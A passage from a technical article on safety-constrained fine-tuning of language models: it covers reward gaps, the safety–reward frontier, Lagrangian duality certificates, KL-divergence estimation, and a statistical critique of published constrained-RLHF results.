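The lead is therefore at most λ* v. In the three-response example, the unconstrained optimum has a violation of 0.6, so its lead is at most 0.6 × 0.693 ≈ 0.416. Subtracting 0.193 for its divergence from π* leaves a lead of 0.223. The policy that always gives the unsafe answer has a violation of 1, which raises the bound to 0.693. Its divergence from π* also subtracts 0.693, so its R-OPT is zero even though it is a bad policy.

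A small reward gap is much more informative when the policy is known to meet the constraint. Both terms are then at least zero, so neither can exceed the gap. If the gap is 0.01 in the example, the policy's slack is at most 0.01/λ* ≈ 0.014 and its divergence from π* is at most 0.01 nats. These bounds may not hold if the policy violates the constraint.

The constraint also changes how to read a training curve. Tang and colleagues point out that, in the unconstrained problem, a fall in KL(π ‖ π*) is equivalent to a rise in J. When the constraint binds, KL(π ‖ π*) and J can rise together, as they do on the way from π* to the unconstrained optimum. The sum J(π) + λ* E_π[h] still always rises as KL(π ‖ π*) falls.

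### The frontier

The choice of safety level can make the divergence term positive even without training error, so the divergence and priced terms do not separate training error from a poor choice of safety level. The cautious policy, π_λ for λ = (ln 12)/2 ≈ 1.24, exactly solves a problem with a stricter constraint, yet its divergence from π* is 0.131. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) takes a similar view of suboptimal policies in general. It treats such a policy as the optimum for some modified reward and writes its shortfall as a divergence between that policy and the true optimum.

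Separating a wrong target from poor training requires the best reward available at each level of safety. Zhang and colleagues use a perturbation function for this in their proofs:

P*(ε) = the largest J(π) among policies with E_π[h] ≥ ε

At ε = 0 this is J(π*). Its graph is a frontier, because no policy with average utility ε can have a regularised reward above P*(ε). Raising ε leaves fewer policies to choose from, so P* never increases, and it is concave because the underlying problem is convex. Adding and subtracting P* at the policy's own average utility splits the reward gap in two:

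J(π*) − J(π) = [J(π*) − P*(E_π[h])] + [P*(E_π[h]) − J(π)]

The first bracket is movement along the frontier, the reward that even a perfectly trained policy would gain or lose by having π's level of constraint utility. The second is the frontier gap, the difference in reward between π and the highest-reward policy that is at least as safe. The frontier gap is never negative, because P* is the maximum reward over a set of policies that includes π.

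The frontier gap is also at most β KL(π ‖ π*). To see this, apply weak duality to the problem with required level ε, which gives P*(ε) ≤ D(λ*) − λ* ε. Now set ε = E_π[h] and subtract J(π):

P*(E_π[h]) − J(π) ≤ J(π*) − J(π) − λ* E_π[h] = β KL(π ‖ π*)

Let μ be the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the constraint when the required level is set to π's own average utility. If some policy exceeds that level, repeating the derivation of the reward-gap formula shows that the frontier gap is exactly β KL(π ‖ π_μ). The frontier gap therefore measures π's divergence from the optimal policy for the safety level π actually has, while the reward-gap formula measures its divergence from the one for the level originally required.

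In the example, every policy on the frontier gives the safe answer twice as often as a refusal. If it gives the unsafe answer with probability p, its average utility is 1 − 2p and its regularised reward is

p ln(3/p) + (1 − p) ln(3/(4(1 − p)))

This describes the frontier for average utilities of −0.6 and above. Below −0.6 the constraint does not bind, and P* stays at 1.322, the score of the unconstrained optimum. The table shows both splits for the four policies.

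| Policy | Reward gap | β KL(π ‖ π*) | λ* E_π[h] | Movement along frontier | Frontier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Unconstrained optimum | −0.223 | 0.193 | −0.416 | −0.223 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.477 | 0.131 | 0.347 | 0.477 | 0 |
| Refuser | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0 | 0 | 0.549 |

(The second and third columns of numbers add up to the first, and so do the last two, apart from rounding.)

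The cautious policy and the refuser have similar reward gaps but need different fixes. The cautious policy already earns the highest reward possible at its level of safety, so more training on the same objective would not improve it. Its developer should either lower the multiplier or decide that the extra safety is worth the lost reward. The refuser needs better training because its whole loss comes from falling below the frontier, which no change to the required level would fix.

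A policy can violate the constraint and lie below the frontier yet show no gap in reward. The policy that always gives the unsafe answer gains 0.223 in regularised reward by moving along the frontier and loses 0.223 by lying below it. The unconstrained optimum is safer and has a higher regularised reward, so this policy is a bad one even for someone with no interest in safety.

With several constraints, ε becomes a list of required levels, and the frontier gap compares π with the best policy that does at least as well on every constraint utility. Published trade-off curves plot the reward and safety of several trained models. These curves only approximate the frontier from below, because each model may have a frontier gap of its own.

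### Bounding the reward gap without the optimum

All of this assumes that J(π*) is known, which it is in a three-response example and generally isn't for a language model. The dual function provides a substitute. For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least J(π*), so

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ D(λ) − J(π)

The right-hand side does not depend on π* or λ*. The formula for D uses only responses from the reference policy, and J(π) requires only the tuned policy's responses and their probabilities under the two models. A bound of this kind is a duality certificate, which anyone can check regardless of the method that produced λ.

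Suppose a developer guesses λ = 1 in the example, where D(1) ≈ 1.145.

| Policy | J(π) | Bound, D(1) − J(π) | True reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.069 | 0.076 | 0.029 |
| Unconstrained optimum | 1.322 | −0.177 | −0.223 |
| Cautious | 0.621 | 0.524 | 0.477 |
| Refuser | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.549 |

Every bound is too high by D(1) − D(λ*) = 0.046. This excess depends on λ and not on the policy, so a better choice of λ tightens all the bounds by the same amount. The excess is 0.019 at λ = 0.5 and 0.223 at λ = 0.

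The negative bound for the unconstrained optimum is useful because a policy whose J exceeds D(λ) for some λ ≥ 0 must violate the constraint. The developer can conclude this without scoring any of the policy's responses for safety.

If a policy π meets the constraint, J(π*) lies between J(π) and D(λ). The textbook appendix *A.6 Lagrange Duality* notes that such an interval gives optimisation algorithms a non-heuristic stopping rule. Here, training would stop when the interval is narrow enough, rather than when the reward curve looks flat.

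The lower end of that interval does not hold for a policy that violates the constraint, because such a policy may have a higher J than π*. Its lead is at most λ* v, and any policy with slack gives an upper bound on λ*, by the argument that Wachi and colleagues use. The cautious policy exceeds the required level by 0.5, so λ* is at most (D(1) − 0.621)/0.5 ≈ 1.05, and the unconstrained optimum can lead π* by at most 0.6 × 1.05 ≈ 0.63. This bound uses only known quantities, but it is loose, since the true lead is 0.223.

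The frontier gap has a certificate too. Weak duality for the problem with required level E_π[h] gives, for every λ ≥ 0,

P*(E_π[h]) − J(π) ≤ D(λ) − λ E_π[h] − J(π)

For the cautious policy at λ = 1, the right side is 1.145 − 0.5 − 0.621 ≈ 0.024, so the policy is almost on the frontier, even though the bound on the reward gap at the same λ allowed a gap of up to 0.524. Minimising the right side over λ gives the exact frontier gap whenever strong duality holds at that level. This is a search over one number per constraint, so the frontier gap is no harder to compute than λ*.

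D(λ) is the maximum of J + λ E[h] over all policies, so the value reached by a model trained to maximise r + λh cannot exceed D(λ) and may fall below it. If training at λ = 1 never moved the model away from the reference policy, for example, the recorded value would be 1.069. That is below J(π*), and using it as D(1) would wrongly imply that the reference policy has no reward gap. Computing D from its closed form avoids this problem, though sampling error can still make the estimate too low.

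A large certificate may also just mean that λ was a poor guess. Trying a different λ can rule that out, but we cannot use the certificate to tell training error apart from the limits of the network.

### Reducing the gaps to one number

Someone choosing between fifty training runs wants a ranking, but the two gaps rank one run above another only if it is better on both. The gaps can be combined in several ways. The table gives the resulting shortfalls from π* for the four policies (lower is better), with a rank in the last column.

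| Policy | Slack and violation both priced at λ* | Only violation priced at λ* | Violation charged at 2 | Feasibility first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 1 |
| Unconstrained optimum | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.977 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0.131 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 2 |
| Refuser | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 3 |

The reference policy wins every time, since it is nearly optimal in this example. The order of the others depends on the method.

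Subtracting λ* E_π[h] from the reward gap accounts for both slack and violation. By the reward-gap formula, the result is β KL(π ‖ π*), which is never negative and is zero only for π*. This summary has the strongest mathematical justification of the four, but it doesn't show whether a policy errs towards danger or caution. With several constraints, it also lets a surplus on one offset a violation of another, at a rate set by their multipliers.

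Penalizing violations without giving credit for slack avoids this. The summary is then the reward gap plus c times the violation, for some penalty weight c. If c is at least λ*, no policy can score better than π*, because a violation of v raises J by at most λ* v and adds a penalty of c v. If c is smaller, some violating policy scores better. At c = 0.5, the policy π_0.5, which gives the unsafe answer 60% of the time, beats π* by 0.019. If the violation is squared, small violations add almost no penalty, so whenever λ* is positive some violating policy beats π*, however large c is. With c = 10 in the example, the best-scoring policy has a violation of about 0.033.

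Setting c = λ* is therefore enough to rank π* first, but it may not rank the other policies sensibly. In the table, it puts the unconstrained optimum well ahead of the cautious policy, even though only the cautious policy meets the constraint. Reversing that order requires c to be above about 1.17.

One problem is that λ* only measures how the optimal reward responds to small changes in the constraint level. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive it as the slope of the optimal value at the original constraint level, and the frontier curves away from the tangent line at that point.

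| Required average utility | Best J, P*(ε) | Prediction from λ* |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.322 | 1.515 |
| −0.1 | 1.163 | 1.168 |
| 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.1 | 1.024 | 1.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.752 |
| 0.9 | −0.020 | 0.475 |

For a change of 0.1 in either direction, the linear prediction is off by about 0.005. At −0.6, the predicted reward gain from the violation is 0.416, but the largest possible gain is 0.223. Meeting a required level of 0.9 lowers reward by 1.118, almost twice the predicted 0.624. The predicted change in reward is never below the true change, so a linear prediction always overstates the reward gained from a large violation and understates the reward lost to a large improvement in safety.

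Zhang and colleagues show that while the constraint binds, the frontier P*(ε) lies below the straight line by at least ε²/(2L), where L is an upper bound on the second derivative of D. In the example L is 1, so at ε = −0.6 the correction is at least 0.18, which lowers the prediction from 1.515 to 1.335. The true value is 1.322. A developer who knows L can therefore estimate when the straight-line prediction stops being reliable.

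The other difficulty is conceptual, and correcting for curvature does not remove it. λ* measures how much reward is lost by requiring slightly more safety, not how much harm less safety would do. If safety can be increased with little loss of reward, λ* is small, and violations count for little in a summary that uses it, however harmful they are.

In the extreme case, the constraint has slack at the optimum and its Lagrange multiplier is zero. Consider the version of the example where the unsafe answer earns no reward and π* is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A policy that is unsafe 60% of the time violates the constraint by 0.2. If it divides its other responses in the same proportions as π*, its shortfall is 0.081. A policy that is unsafe 20% of the time and divides the rest in the same way has a shortfall of 0.092. With a multiplier of zero, the violating policy ranks higher because its violation doesn't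 affect its score. A penalty meant to reflect harm therefore has to be based on a judgement of how harmful violations are.

Putting feasibility first avoids having to choose how heavily to penalize violations. Every policy that meets the constraints ranks above every policy that doesn't, compliant policies rank by J, and the others rank by violation. This treats the constraints as non-negotiable, but it hides how close a policy is to the threshold. A policy identical to π* except for a violation of 0.001 would rank below one that refuses every request, whose J is −1.386. When the constraint binds, π* meets it exactly, so even a tiny error in measuring average utility can move π* from first place to below the policy that refuses everything.

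The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance, and λ* is suited to estimating its effect because a tolerance is a small change. If a violation of up to τ counts as compliance, a policy can exceed the regularised reward of π* by at most λ* τ. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 can add at most 0.035. That is slightly more than the whole gain of 0.029 from optimal fine-tuning, so even this tolerance would be too large for comparing methods.

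## Measuring the tuned policy and reading published results

In the three-response example, we can calculate every average exactly. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so developers have to estimate the regularised reward J(π) and the average utility E_π[h] from samples. The errors in those estimates can easily be as large as the gaps they are trying to measure.

### From samples to two averages

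The evaluation should use prompts that played no part in training but come from the same source, because the averages in the original problem run over that source. For each prompt, sample a few responses from the tuned policy and a few from the reference policy, and score all of them with the reward and safety models. Each response from the tuned policy also needs its probability under both policies. Two numbers then summarise each prompt:

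- for J(π), the average of r − β ln(π/π_ref) over the tuned policy's responses
- for E_π[h], the tuned policy's average safety score, minus the reference policy's, minus the margin b

The means of the per-prompt numbers over all n prompts estimate J(π) and E_π[h]. The standard error of each mean is the standard deviation of its n per-prompt numbers divided by √n, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. Subtracting the reference policy's safety score on each prompt removes the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, which usually narrows the interval.

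The sample size n should count prompts, not responses, because responses to the same prompt tend to have similar scores. For example, almost any answer to a question about bread is safe. Let ρ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts, and suppose the evaluation samples k responses to each prompt. The true variance of the mean is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance calculated by assuming independent responses. With k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the interval should be 22% wider than it would be under that assumption. In one of their training steps, Zhang and colleagues draw 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. If ρ were 0.5 there, those 38,400 responses would carry as much information as about 1,180 independent ones. Adding prompts therefore usually improves precision more than adding responses per prompt.

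The formula for the optimal policy supplies a further check that needs no estimate of π*. Rearranged, it becomes

r + λh − β ln(π_λ/π_ref) = β ln Z(x)

The right side is the same for every response to a prompt. After training at some multiplier λ, a developer can compute the left side for several responses to one prompt and compare the values. In the example with λ = ln 2, every response from π* gives 1.10, while the cautious policy gives 1.79 for unsafe answers and 0.69 for the others. Any spread means that training has not reached π_λ. A lack of spread does not prove that it has, because the check covers only responses that the policy gives, and a policy that always gives the unsafe answer also has no spread.

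### Estimating the KL divergence

J(π) includes the KL divergence from the reference policy, an average over whole responses that nobody can compute exactly for two language models. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several estimators. The simplest averages ln(π/π_ref) over sampled responses. It is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is.

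A popular remedy, due to Schulman, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each term. The addition averages to zero, so in principle it introduces no bias, and the sum for each response can't be negative. Amini and colleagues propose going token by token instead. At each position in a sampled response, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, over the whole vocabulary, and then add up the positions. The result is unbiased, never negative, and has a variance no higher than that of the simple average. It adds little cost because the networks produce those distributions anyway. (Statisticians call the technique Rao-Blackwellisation.)

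Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. With one sample per prompt, the simple average and the token-by-token estimate both gave 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. Schulman's version gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute its high variance to responses that were common under the reference model but rare after tuning, for which π_ref/π is very large, and its bias to numerical instability in computing that ratio.

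The three-response example shows why people like Schulman's version. For π*, which stays close to the reference policy, it cuts the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate from 0.23 to 0.03. But for the optimum at b = 0.9, which gives the unsafe answer 5% of the time compared with the reference policy's 50%, it raises the standard deviation from 0.73 to 1.42. Safety training deliberately makes some of the reference policy's common responses rare, so Schulman's version seems a poor estimator for measuring the effects of that training.

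Errors in the KL divergence are multiplied by β in J(π). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.16 nats changes J by only 0.016, far less than the usual sampling error in the reward. Leaving out the divergence is more serious, since every 10 nats changes J by as much as one point of reward.

### Decoding settings

Huang et al. and Zhang et al. both generated responses with top_p = 0.9. At each step, this setting keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The policy in the objective has no such cut-off, so these samples come from a different policy.

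Applying the same rule to whole responses in the example gives a rough idea of the consequences. For the optimum at b = 0.9, the unsafe answer disappears, and the measured average utility is 1 instead of 0.9. A model that sometimes gives unsafe answers would therefore look perfectly safe. The rule can also make a policy look worse. The unconstrained optimum loses its refusals, so its measured share of unsafe answers rises from 80% to 86% and its measured average utility falls from −0.6 to −0.71. In a language model the cut-off applies at every token, and the direction of the combined effect is hard to predict.

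The KL estimate is also wrong if someone samples with top_p = 0.9 but takes the probabilities from the full model. For the optimum at b = 0.9, the estimate averages 0.70 nats, which matches neither the policy's actual divergence of 0.55 nor the truncated version's 0.75.

If users will receive responses generated with top_p = 0.9, evaluating at that setting is the right way to measure how safe those responses are. But comparing the tuned policy with π* requires samples from the policy's full distribution.

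### The utility gap when the constraint binds

When the constraint binds, π* meets it exactly, so the utility gap is E_π[h], the tuned policy's safety gain over the reference policy minus the required margin. Measuring this gap doesn't require an estimate of π*, but measuring the reward gap does.

The shortcut requires knowing that the constraint binds, which it does whenever the unconstrained optimum violates it. Huang and colleagues give evidence of this for their own experiments and for those of Zhang and colleagues, which use the same reference policy, scoring models and β. They predicted from samples of the reference policy that the optimal policy at λ = 0.1 would be 1.42 points less safe than the reference policy. Average utility never falls as λ rises, so the unconstrained optimum, at λ = 0, cannot be safer than that. The constraint therefore binds at every margin of zero or more.

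Sampling noise makes the absolute value of an estimated gap positive on average, even when the true gap is zero. Suppose the true utility gap is zero and its estimate has a 95% interval of ±0.72, as in some of the results below. The standard error is then 0.37, and the absolute value of the estimate averages 0.29. The maximum in U-OPT adds to the bias, and with two such constraints, estimated independently, it would average 0.41. The bias from the absolute value shrinks as the true gap grows, and is below 0.01 when the gap equals the half-width of the interval. Reporting the signed gap with its interval avoids the problem.

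### Testing a constraint with stated confidence

A developer about to release a model may care less about the size of the gap than about whether the model meets the requirement at all. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build this question into training. They set aside some prompts, train a candidate on the rest, and compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average harm cost over the prompts they set aside:

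average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m

Here m is the number of those prompts and t comes from Student's t distribution for a chosen error rate δ. If the bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the untuned model. The algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint with probability at most δ.

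The t-test assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this assumption if the costs are bounded, but it can require a much larger margin. With 4,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and costs between −50 and 30, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.36 points to the average, while a t-test with a standard deviation of 15 adds 0.30. With either method, the guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as the test set, so it no longer holds if users learn to phrase harmful requests differently.

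A policy exactly on the limit passes such a test only a fraction δ of the time. When the constraint binds, π* is exactly on the limit, so the test would usually reject the policy that training aims for. With δ = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.37, a policy needs about 0.94 points of slack to have a 90% chance of passing. Huang and colleagues' estimates imply that, near a margin of 3, each extra point of margin lowers regularised reward by roughly 0.8 points, so 0.94 points of slack would lower it by at least 0.7 points. Quadrupling the number of test prompts would halve the slack needed.

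Chittepu and colleagues create this slack deliberately by training against a pessimistic version of the constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. They ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, and none returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so this is decent evidence that the rate is lower. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

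In a further experiment, they tightened the cost limit from 0 to −4, −7, −9 and −12 on a 3-billion-parameter model. Their method met all five limits, and Safe RLHF met only the first three. They ran each setting once and reported only whether the model met the limit, so we don't know how far Safe RLHF was from meeting the last two.

### One-shot against multi-shot training

Zhang and colleagues give enough detail to compute the gaps. Their reference policy is Alpaca-7B, which readily produces both safe and unsafe answers, and their prompts come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They score answers with the Beaver reward and cost models, which Dai and colleagues trained, and set β to 0.1.

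The experiments compare two ways of choosing the multiplier. One-shot training, which Huang and colleagues introduced, computes λ once from samples of the reference policy and then trains the network on r + λh for four epochs. Multi-shot training starts from the same λ but measures the current network's safety after each epoch, raising λ if the gain is below the margin and lowering it if the gain is above. Both methods create their own training data by labelling pairs of responses according to the combined score, and then apply DPO. The repeated measurements add about two and a half hours to multi-shot training, for a total of six hours per model.

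One-shot training picks λ for the best distribution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out that a network may be unable to reach that distribution. Multi-shot training can correct for this because it measures the network itself.

The table shows the gains over the reference policy on test prompts, with two responses per prompt. The gap is the safety gain minus the required margin. This equals the signed utility gap because the constraint binds.

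| Required margin | Multi-shot: safety gain | Gap | One-shot: safety gain | Gap | Multi-shot: helpfulness gain | One-shot: helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | +0.47 | 0.35 | −2.65 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 | −0.53 | 1.88 | −2.12 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 | +0.76 | 2.29 | −2.71 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 | +0.15 | 5.23 | −0.77 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 | +0.14 | 6.50 | −0.50 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
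| 8 | 8.73 | +0.73 | 9.29 | +1.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 | +2.42 | 9.57 | +0.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The average size of the gap is 0.74 for multi-shot training and 1.52 for one-shot training. The 95% intervals for the safety gains have half-widths of 0.45 to 0.72 for multi-shot and 0.33 to 0.42 for one-shot. Four of the seven multi-shot intervals contain the required margin, and none of the one-shot intervals do. One-shot training falls short at the five lowest margins, while multi-shot training falls short only at a margin of 4, by an amount that noise could explain.

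The published multi-shot results for margins 3 and 4 match to three decimals in both scores and all four interval endpoints. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree that closely, so one model or one set of results seems to appear twice. If so, the table covers only six multi-shot models, and at least one of the gaps +0.47 and −0.53 does not belong in it.

At margin 9, the one-shot model is much closer to the required level, but the multi-shot model is 1.85 points safer and 2.61 points more helpful. Ranking the two by U-OPT would therefore favor the model that scores lower on both measures. The multi-shot model's multiplier was probably too high for its intended margin, which is a real error, but the model still performed better for its multiplier than the one-shot model did for its own.

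The reward gap is a different matter. Zhang and colleagues report neither R-OPT nor the KL divergence of any trained model, in the paper or its appendix, so their helpfulness gains are raw rewards. Those gains still say something about the frontier gap. At margin 3, the multi-shot model is safer than the one-shot model and has 1.95 points more raw reward. The one-shot model's frontier gap is therefore at least

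1.95 − 0.1 × (extra KL divergence of the multi-shot model)

The frontier gap is at least 0.95 if the multi-shot model is 10 nats further from the reference policy, but the bound is useless if the model is 20 nats further. An additional column of KL estimates would have shown how much further it is.

### Predicted and actual safety

Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test of one-shot training a year earlier. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Alpaca-7B and used the responses to predict the safety gain of the optimal policy at eight multipliers. They then trained a network at each multiplier and measured its actual gain, and they computed confidence intervals by resampling the results 1,000 times.

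| λ | Predicted safety gain | 95% interval for the actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside their intervals, one of them at the edge. In the other two cases, the trained model was safer than predicted. The predictions differ from the interval midpoints by about 0.2 points on average. Each prediction is also the margin for which that λ is optimal, so these small differences are utility gaps.

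This is hard to reconcile with the later results. A one-shot model with a predicted gain of 2.82 actually gained between 2.49 and 3.07 here, while Zhang and colleagues' one-shot model for margin 3 gained between 0.02 and 0.68. Both teams used the same reference policy, dataset, scoring models, β and decoding settings. Huang and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of four and used smaller batches, and the two teams may have arrived at somewhat different multipliers. None of these differences would obviously reduce the safety gain by more than two points.

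Whatever the cause, two implementations of the same method differ by several times the width of the confidence intervals. Those intervals account for the choice of test prompts and responses, but not for variation between training runs, which can be large. When Amini and colleagues repeated each of their reinforcement learning runs five times, reward and KL divergence varied a great deal from run to run with the simple KL estimator. The case for multi-shot training would be much stronger if it still beat a one-shot implementation that works as well as the original.

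### Two constraints at once

With a single binding constraint, a reader can learn almost everything about U-OPT from the signed gap. Results with two constraints are harder to interpret because one may have slack at the optimum. In their harmlessness and humour experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned LLaMA2-7B under 14 pairs of margins and measured the results on 2,000 prompts. Four of the pairs illustrate the range.

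| Required margins (harmlessness, humour) | Actual gains | Differences | Helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.133, 0.039 | −0.067, −0.161 | 1.11 |
| 0.1, 0.45 | 0.153, 0.738 | +0.053, +0.288 | 0.90 |
| 0.3, 1.2 | 0.180, 0.944 | −0.120, −0.256 | 0.84 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 1.082, 1.209 | +0.082, +0.209 | −0.02 |

For margins of (0.2, 0.2), the model misses both requirements. No violation can exceed U-OPT, so U-OPT is at least 0.161, apart from sampling error, whichever constraints bind.

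With margins of (0.1, 0.45), the model meets both requirements and exceeds the humour margin by 0.288. If the humour constraint binds, training has overshot the optimum's humour by that amount. If the constraint has slack, the optimum also exceeds the margin by some unknown amount, and the true gap could be zero. The other runs suggest that the constraint binds. A model with margins of (0.3, 0.3) gained only 0.222 in humour and one with (0.7, 0.25) gained 0.258, so humour does not seem to rise far unless the constraint requires it. This evidence is weak because it comes from trained models, not optima.

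The model trained for (0.3, 1.2) missed both margins by more than its confidence intervals allow. The margins were attainable, because the model trained for (1.0, 1.0) met them on its point estimates, but that model lost nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

Seven of Zhang and colleagues' 14 models meet both constraints by their point estimates. Four miss one margin by less than the half-width of the interval, and three miss by more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models generally satisfy both constraints, but "generally close to both" would be a fairer description.

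### Trade-off curves and hypervolume

Most papers in this area, including Zhang et al. and Huang et al., compare methods by plotting helpfulness against safety for several models trained at different multipliers or margins. Such a curve can show that one method beats another, because the better method's points lie further out. At six of the seven margins in the table above, the multi-shot model scores higher than the one-shot model on both helpfulness and safety. At the other, margin 8, it scores 2.65 points higher on helpfulness but 0.56 points lower on safety.

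Hypervolume reduces a curve to one number. With two scores, it is the area covered by all points that are at least as good as a chosen corner, and no better than some trained model, on both scores. With the reference policy as the corner, the multi-shot models in the table cover an area of 98 and the one-shot models 66, a lead of 48%. The lead depends on the corner, and shrinks to 18% when the corner is ten points lower on both axes.

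Neither the curve nor its hypervolume accounts for the margin each model had to meet, so a method could miss every margin badly and still produce an excellent curve. The one-shot models for margins 3, 4 and 5 have the largest shortfalls in the table, each more than two points. But the one-shot model for margin 6 is better than all three on both scores, so deleting them would leave the hypervolume at 66.

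Plotting raw reward can also mislead, because it leaves out the KL penalty and a method can push its curve outwards by moving further from the reference policy. Plotting J(π) against average safety would fix this. Amini and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence for 36 models trained with two different KL estimators and a range of values for β. The token-by-token estimator produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both measures. This is good evidence for that estimator, though their task had no safety constraint.

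Win rates also compare methods, and small samples make them noisy. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the model of Chittepu and colleagues less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied. The 95% interval for that 17-point lead is about ±17 points. Its lead in helpfulness, 55% to 30%, is clearer. Ties also make a win rate hard to interpret without the loss rate. On a different set of prompts, designed to test safety, the same model won only 28% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF but lost only 17%. Zhang and colleagues plot only the share of strict wins for multi-shot over one-shot training, so a value below 50% in their charts doesn't necessarily mean that multi-shot training did worse.

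Comparing trained models with each other can't show how far the better one is from the optimum. The multi-shot curve might almost touch the frontier, or both curves might lie several points below it, and the plots would look the same. Telling these cases apart requires an upper bound on the optimum from the dual function.

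## Estimating the constrained optimum from samples

The reward gap compares a tuned policy with π*, which nobody can sample from directly. But by strong duality, J(π*) equals D(λ*), which a developer could estimate before training anything, given enough responses from the reference policy. The number of responses needed can be too large to collect, and the usual checks do not reliably reveal when a sample is too small.

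### The plug-in method

Huang and colleagues compute a plug-in estimate of D(λ) by replacing each average in its formula with a sample average. For one constraint, the estimate works as follows.

1. Draw I responses from the reference policy to each of K prompts, and score every response for reward r and safety g.
2. Average g over all the responses, and subtract this average and the margin b from each safety score to get h.
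3. For a trial λ, compute s = r + λh for every response. For each prompt, take the mean of exp(s/β) over its I responses, take the logarithm, and multiply by β. The average of the results over prompts is the estimate D̂(λ).
4. Give each response a weight w, equal to exp(s/β) divided by the sum of exp(s/β) over all responses to the same prompt. The weighted average of h, averaged over prompts, is the slope of D̂ at λ.
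5. Subtract a small multiple of the slope from λ, replace a negative result with zero, and repeat from step 3 until λ settles. This is projected gradient descent.
6. At the final value, λ̂, take D̂(λ̂) as the estimate of J(π*). The weighted averages of r, h and ln(Iw) estimate the raw reward, utility and KL divergence of π*.

At β = 0.1, a combined score of 9 gives e^90, which is too large for single-precision arithmetic. Programs therefore subtract the largest exponent from all the exponents first and add it back after taking the logarithm.

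Huang and colleagues used this method to obtain the predicted safety gains in the previous section, with 128 responses per prompt and β = 0.1. The scores can be reused for other margins and other values of β, so the method takes very little compute compared with training. If the multiple in step 5 is too large, the search overshoots and diverges. Their predicted safety gain rises from 0.09 at λ = 0.35 to 1.20 at λ = 0.5, so the slope of D̂ changes by about 7 per unit of λ there, and the largest safe multiple is about 0.27. With a single constraint, bisection avoids this problem.

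The steps above give the exact solution to a different problem, in which the reference policy can produce only the I sampled responses to each prompt, each with probability 1/I. The estimated optimum therefore includes only sampled responses, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln I, which is 4.85 nats for 128 responses. The GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues tuned to write positive reviews was 6.76 nats from its reference policy, so a sample of 128 could not have represented even that modest change.

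### Why the estimate is too low

The sample mean of exp(s/β) is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of ln Z. Because the logarithm is concave, underestimating Z lowers the logarithm by more than overestimating Z by the same amount raises it. D̂(λ) is therefore below D(λ) on average.

The three-response example shows how large the bias is in an easy case. At λ = ln 2, the true value is 1.099. With one response per prompt, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the estimate averages 1.069, which is the reference policy's score. With two responses per prompt, it averages 1.084. More prompts would make these averages more precise but would not move them closer to 1.099, because the bias arises within each prompt.

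Minimising over λ lowers the estimate further, because D̂ is noisy and the search tends to select values of λ where it happens to be low. The minimum of D̂ is therefore on average no higher than D̂(λ*). Choosing λ on half of the prompts and evaluating D̂ on the other half removes the part of this effect that comes from noise between prompts. It does not remove the bias within each prompt, which can vary with λ and so shift the minimum.

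Both errors make the tuned policy look closer to the optimum than it is, and they can make a policy that meets the constraint appear to beat π*. A negative reward gap normally proves that the policy violates the constraint, but one computed from D̂(λ̂) may only mean that the sample was too small.

### How many responses are enough

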